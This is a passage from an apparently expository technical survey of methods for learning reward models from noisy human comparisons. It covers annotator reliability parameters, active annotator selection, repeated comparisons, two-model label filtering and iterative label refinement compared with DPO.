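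Of these two annotators, the noisier one is more informative at any gap above about 3.3. More generally, the most informative β is about 2.4/Δ, at which an annotator picks the better response 92% of the time. If the developer only wants to know which response is better, the reliable annotator is always the better choice. At a gap of 4, a single label from the reliable annotator is right 98% of the time, compared with 88% for the noisier one.

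The advantage of using noisier annotators also depends on the scale model being correct. In the flip model, an annotator with q = 0.9 picks the better response 89% of the time at a gap of 4, about as often as the annotator with β = 0.5. But each of their labels provides only 0.002 of Fisher information about the gap, about a thirteenth as much, because their mistakes are misclicks, which are equally likely at any gap. Before deliberately sending questions to noisier annotators, a developer should check that their accuracy improves as pairs get easier.

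### Algorithms that choose annotators

Barnett and colleagues turned this idea into an algorithm. It maintains a probability distribution over possible reward functions and calculates, for each annotator, the distribution's expected accuracy after one more answer from them. It then asks the annotator whose answer would give the highest expected accuracy. They tested it on restaurant recommendations with 21 simulated annotators, whose β values ran from 0 to 4. Over 100 questions, it learned the reward more accurately than methods that always asked the most reliable annotator, chose annotators at random, or always asked someone with β = 1.

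The algorithm started with reliable annotators, whose answers quickly established which features were good or bad. As that became more certain, it switched to noisier annotators to estimate how much each feature mattered. It planned only one question ahead and assumed that every annotator cost the same and that their β values were known.

*Active Teacher Selection for Reward Learning* (Freedman, Svegliato and colleagues, 2023) describes a system that plans further ahead and incurs a cost for each question. At each step, the system either acts on what it has learned or asks someone a question. In one task, it recommends conferences to a student and learns the student's interests by asking three simulated professors to compare types of paper. Across 20 versions of the task, it earned more reward than systems that gathered answers for a fixed period and then stopped. When it could choose when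 to ask but not whom, it usually failed to find the best conference.

Part of the method's advantage over fixed schedules comes from avoiding a professor who is nearly guessing, so the comparison makes the method look better than it should. The professors had β values of 0, 0.01 and 50, and the fixed schedules always asked the one with 0.01. In the paper's example, the relevance scores of the best and worst types of paper differ by 7, and this professor would choose correctly between them only 51.7% of the time.

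A second task used COVID-19 tests in place of annotators, with realistic prices and accuracies. A symptom survey cost $1.20 and had β = 0.36, while an antigen test cost $42 and had β = 1.32. At a gap of 1, the survey provides about 1/9 of the information for 1/35 of the price. The selection method identified the best vaccine with few tests. A strategy that never tested anyone earned slightly more reward during the trial but could not learn which vaccine was best.

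Freedman and colleagues also estimate β by having everyone compare the same pair, which puts the estimates on one scale. In a simulation with true values of 0.01 and 1, the typical error was about 0.25. This is accurate enough to tell the two values apart, but too imprecise for fine decisions about whom to ask. They warn that biased estimates could lead a system to stop asking certain groups.

### Choosing the question and the annotator together

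The choice of question also matters, because a comparison whose outcome is almost certain provides little information, as Liu and colleagues point out in their survey of RLHF. In *Dual Active Learning for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, Liu, Shi and Sun (2024) choose the pair and the annotator jointly and let β vary by subject. Their method selects the combination that most increases the determinant of the total information matrix, which measures how precisely the data determine all the reward weights together. This prevents the method from using all the labels on one well-understood feature.

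In a simulation with 20 annotators and 1,000 labels, choosing both annotators and pairs at random gave an average error of 3.30 in the reward weights. Selecting the annotators but still choosing pairs at random reduced the error to 2.16. Selecting only the pairs helped more, reducing it to 1.48, and selecting both reduced it to 1.25.

The results on PRISM were less clear. The researchers grouped annotators into 14 clusters and questions into 22 topics, then selected 5,000 labels. They used each learned reward to pick the best of two to four responses, and averaged the scores that people had given the chosen ones. Joint selection averaged 69.7 out of 100, compared with 68.7 for random selection, 69.3 for choosing only annotators and 68.4 for choosing only pairs. With larger batches of labels, joint selection's advantage over random selection fell to half a point.

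These gains also depend on estimates of β from existing PRISM labels. To fix the scale, the researchers set β to 1 on one topic for all 14 clusters. Setting it for one cluster would have been enough, so setting it for the other 13 assumes that every cluster is equally reliable on that topic. A developer starting without any labels would have to pay for some before estimating β.

The paper proves that the most reliable annotator is not always the most informative, and therefore suggests that non-lawyers help judge legal answers. The theorem assumes that mistakes follow the scale model, so it doesn't apply to novices who consistently prefer fluent but wrong answers. Their mistakes would bias the reward toward such answers.

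### Asking the same person again

When annotators have different preferences and some care much more than others, one label per person may not reveal which response has the higher average reward. Aiyer and Shao (2026), in *How Many Repeated Pairwise Comparisons Are Needed for Ranking under Heterogeneity?*, calculate how many times each person must judge the same pair. The obvious method estimates each person's reward gap, limits it to a plausible range and averages the results. Limiting the range biases the estimates, so halving the smallest average gap the method must detect requires about four times as many repeats. Better methods need only a fixed number of extra repeats each time that gap halves, and they prove that no method can improve on this rate.

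One of the better methods is easy to apply. If a person picks A in W of d repeats, and β = 1, the estimated gap is

(1 + 1/2 + … + 1/W) − (1 + 1/2 + … + 1/(d − W))

where a sum with no terms is zero. Someone who picks A four times out of five gets an estimate of 1.08, and someone who picks it all five times gets 2.28.

In the population where 70% of people have a gap of +1 and 30% have a gap of −5, B is better on average by 0.8. With one to four labels per person, the average of these estimates still slightly favours A. With five labels it correctly favours B, at −0.02, and with ten it reaches −0.16, which is still far too small.

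Another method draws a random number of repeats for each person and gives extra weight to runs of the same answer. In the paper's simulations, it averaged 1 to 2.24 labels per person, although a few people had to answer many more times.

Both methods assume that every annotator has the same known β and that repeated answers are independent. If people remember their first answer and repeat it, a weak preference will look strong. Different levels of reliability cause a similar problem, because a careless annotator looks like one who has no preference between the options.

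Repeat labels are therefore better than reliability modelling when annotators disagree mainly because they want different things with different intensity. When annotators share a preference and make random mistakes, it is usually better to spend the money on new pairs, as it was in the Crowd-BT simulation.

### Filtering labels with two reward models

If the dataset does not record who labelled what, the developer can still look for suspicious labels. Zhang and colleagues' collaborative reward modelling trains two reward models side by side. For each batch of comparisons, each model selects the labels it scores as most plausible, and the other model trains on them. The share of labels kept is one minus the estimated noise rate. Training also moves from easy pairs to harder ones, which keeps the two models at a similar level.

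This reduces the risk that a model confirms its own errors. The two models make somewhat different errors, so each can reject labels that the other would have accepted.

The method reached an average accuracy of 74.2% with 20% of labels reversed, about 6 points above ordinary training, and 68.2% with 40% reversed, about 5 points above. With no labels reversed, it reached 76.9%, 4 points above. Some of the original labels were probably wrong, but ordering the pairs from easy to hard may also have contributed to this last gain.

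These reversals were random. A bias that most annotators share would affect both models, which would then tend to discard the labels that could correct it. The method suits anonymous data with scattered mistakes. When annotators' names are available and some annotators are much better than others, reliability modelling can use information that this filter ignores, but the paper does not compare the two.

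### Using comparisons to repair demonstrations

Unreliable comparisons may also be more useful at an earlier stage of training. In *Iterative Label Refinement Matters More Than Preference Optimization Under Weak Supervision*, Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt (2025) studied tasks where both the example answers and the comparisons contained many errors. In most of their experiments, a small language model stood in for the unreliable human and supervised a larger one.

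Their method, iterative label refinement, uses comparisons to improve the example answers. It splits the examples into two halves and trains a model on each. Each model then writes new answers to the other half's prompts, so it cannot repeat answers it has memorised. An annotator compares each new answer with the existing one, and the new answer replaces the old one if the annotator prefers it. At most 15% of the examples change in a round, starting with those where the annotator was most confident. The developer then trains a fresh model on the revised examples and repeats the process.

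Even a weak annotator can improve the data this way. Suppose 200 prompts each have one correct and one incorrect answer, and the old answer is correct for 100 of them. An annotator who chooses correctly 60% of the time will raise that number to 120.

The table shows accuracy on school mathematics problems when a 2-billion-parameter model supervised a 7-billion-parameter one.

| Method | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
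|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | 35.9% | 35.2% | 34.6% | 34.1% |
| Robust DPO | 35.7% | 34.9% | 33.9% | 33.9% |
| Iterative label refinement | 36.5% | 37.4% | 38.5% | 37.9% |

Refinement also did better than DPO in the other three simulated settings, which covered database queries, safe responses to instructions, and the same problems with harder supervision. Ye and colleagues attribute the difference to the drift penalty. With unreliable comparisons, DPO needs a strong penalty to avoid learning the errors, but the same penalty prevents it from correcting what the model learned from bad examples. Refinement avoids this conflict because each round starts from the original pretrained model.

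Robust DPO did slightly worse than ordinary DPO in every round. The small model's errors were systematic, and a correction for random reversals cannot remove them.

The comparisons helped, because replacing examples without asking the annotator made the models worse. When the researchers supplied perfect comparisons, DPO improved the model too. They also ran a study in which participants had one to two minutes to write each answer and at most a minute to compare two. Over two rounds, refinement again improved the model more than DPO did, although the participants' comparisons seem to have been fairly reliable.

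None of this shows that refinement beats reliability modelling, because all the comparisons in the simulations came from one small model, which left no differences between annotators to estimate. The researchers also did not test a separate reward model. Refinement looks most promising when the example answers are poor and all the available annotators make similar mistakes. If the examples are already good, refinement can improve them only a little, and the comparisons are better used to learn the reward.

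With several annotators, a developer could use their reliabilities to decide which replacements to accept, so that one very accurate annotator can outvote two weak ones, as in Dawid and Skene's method.
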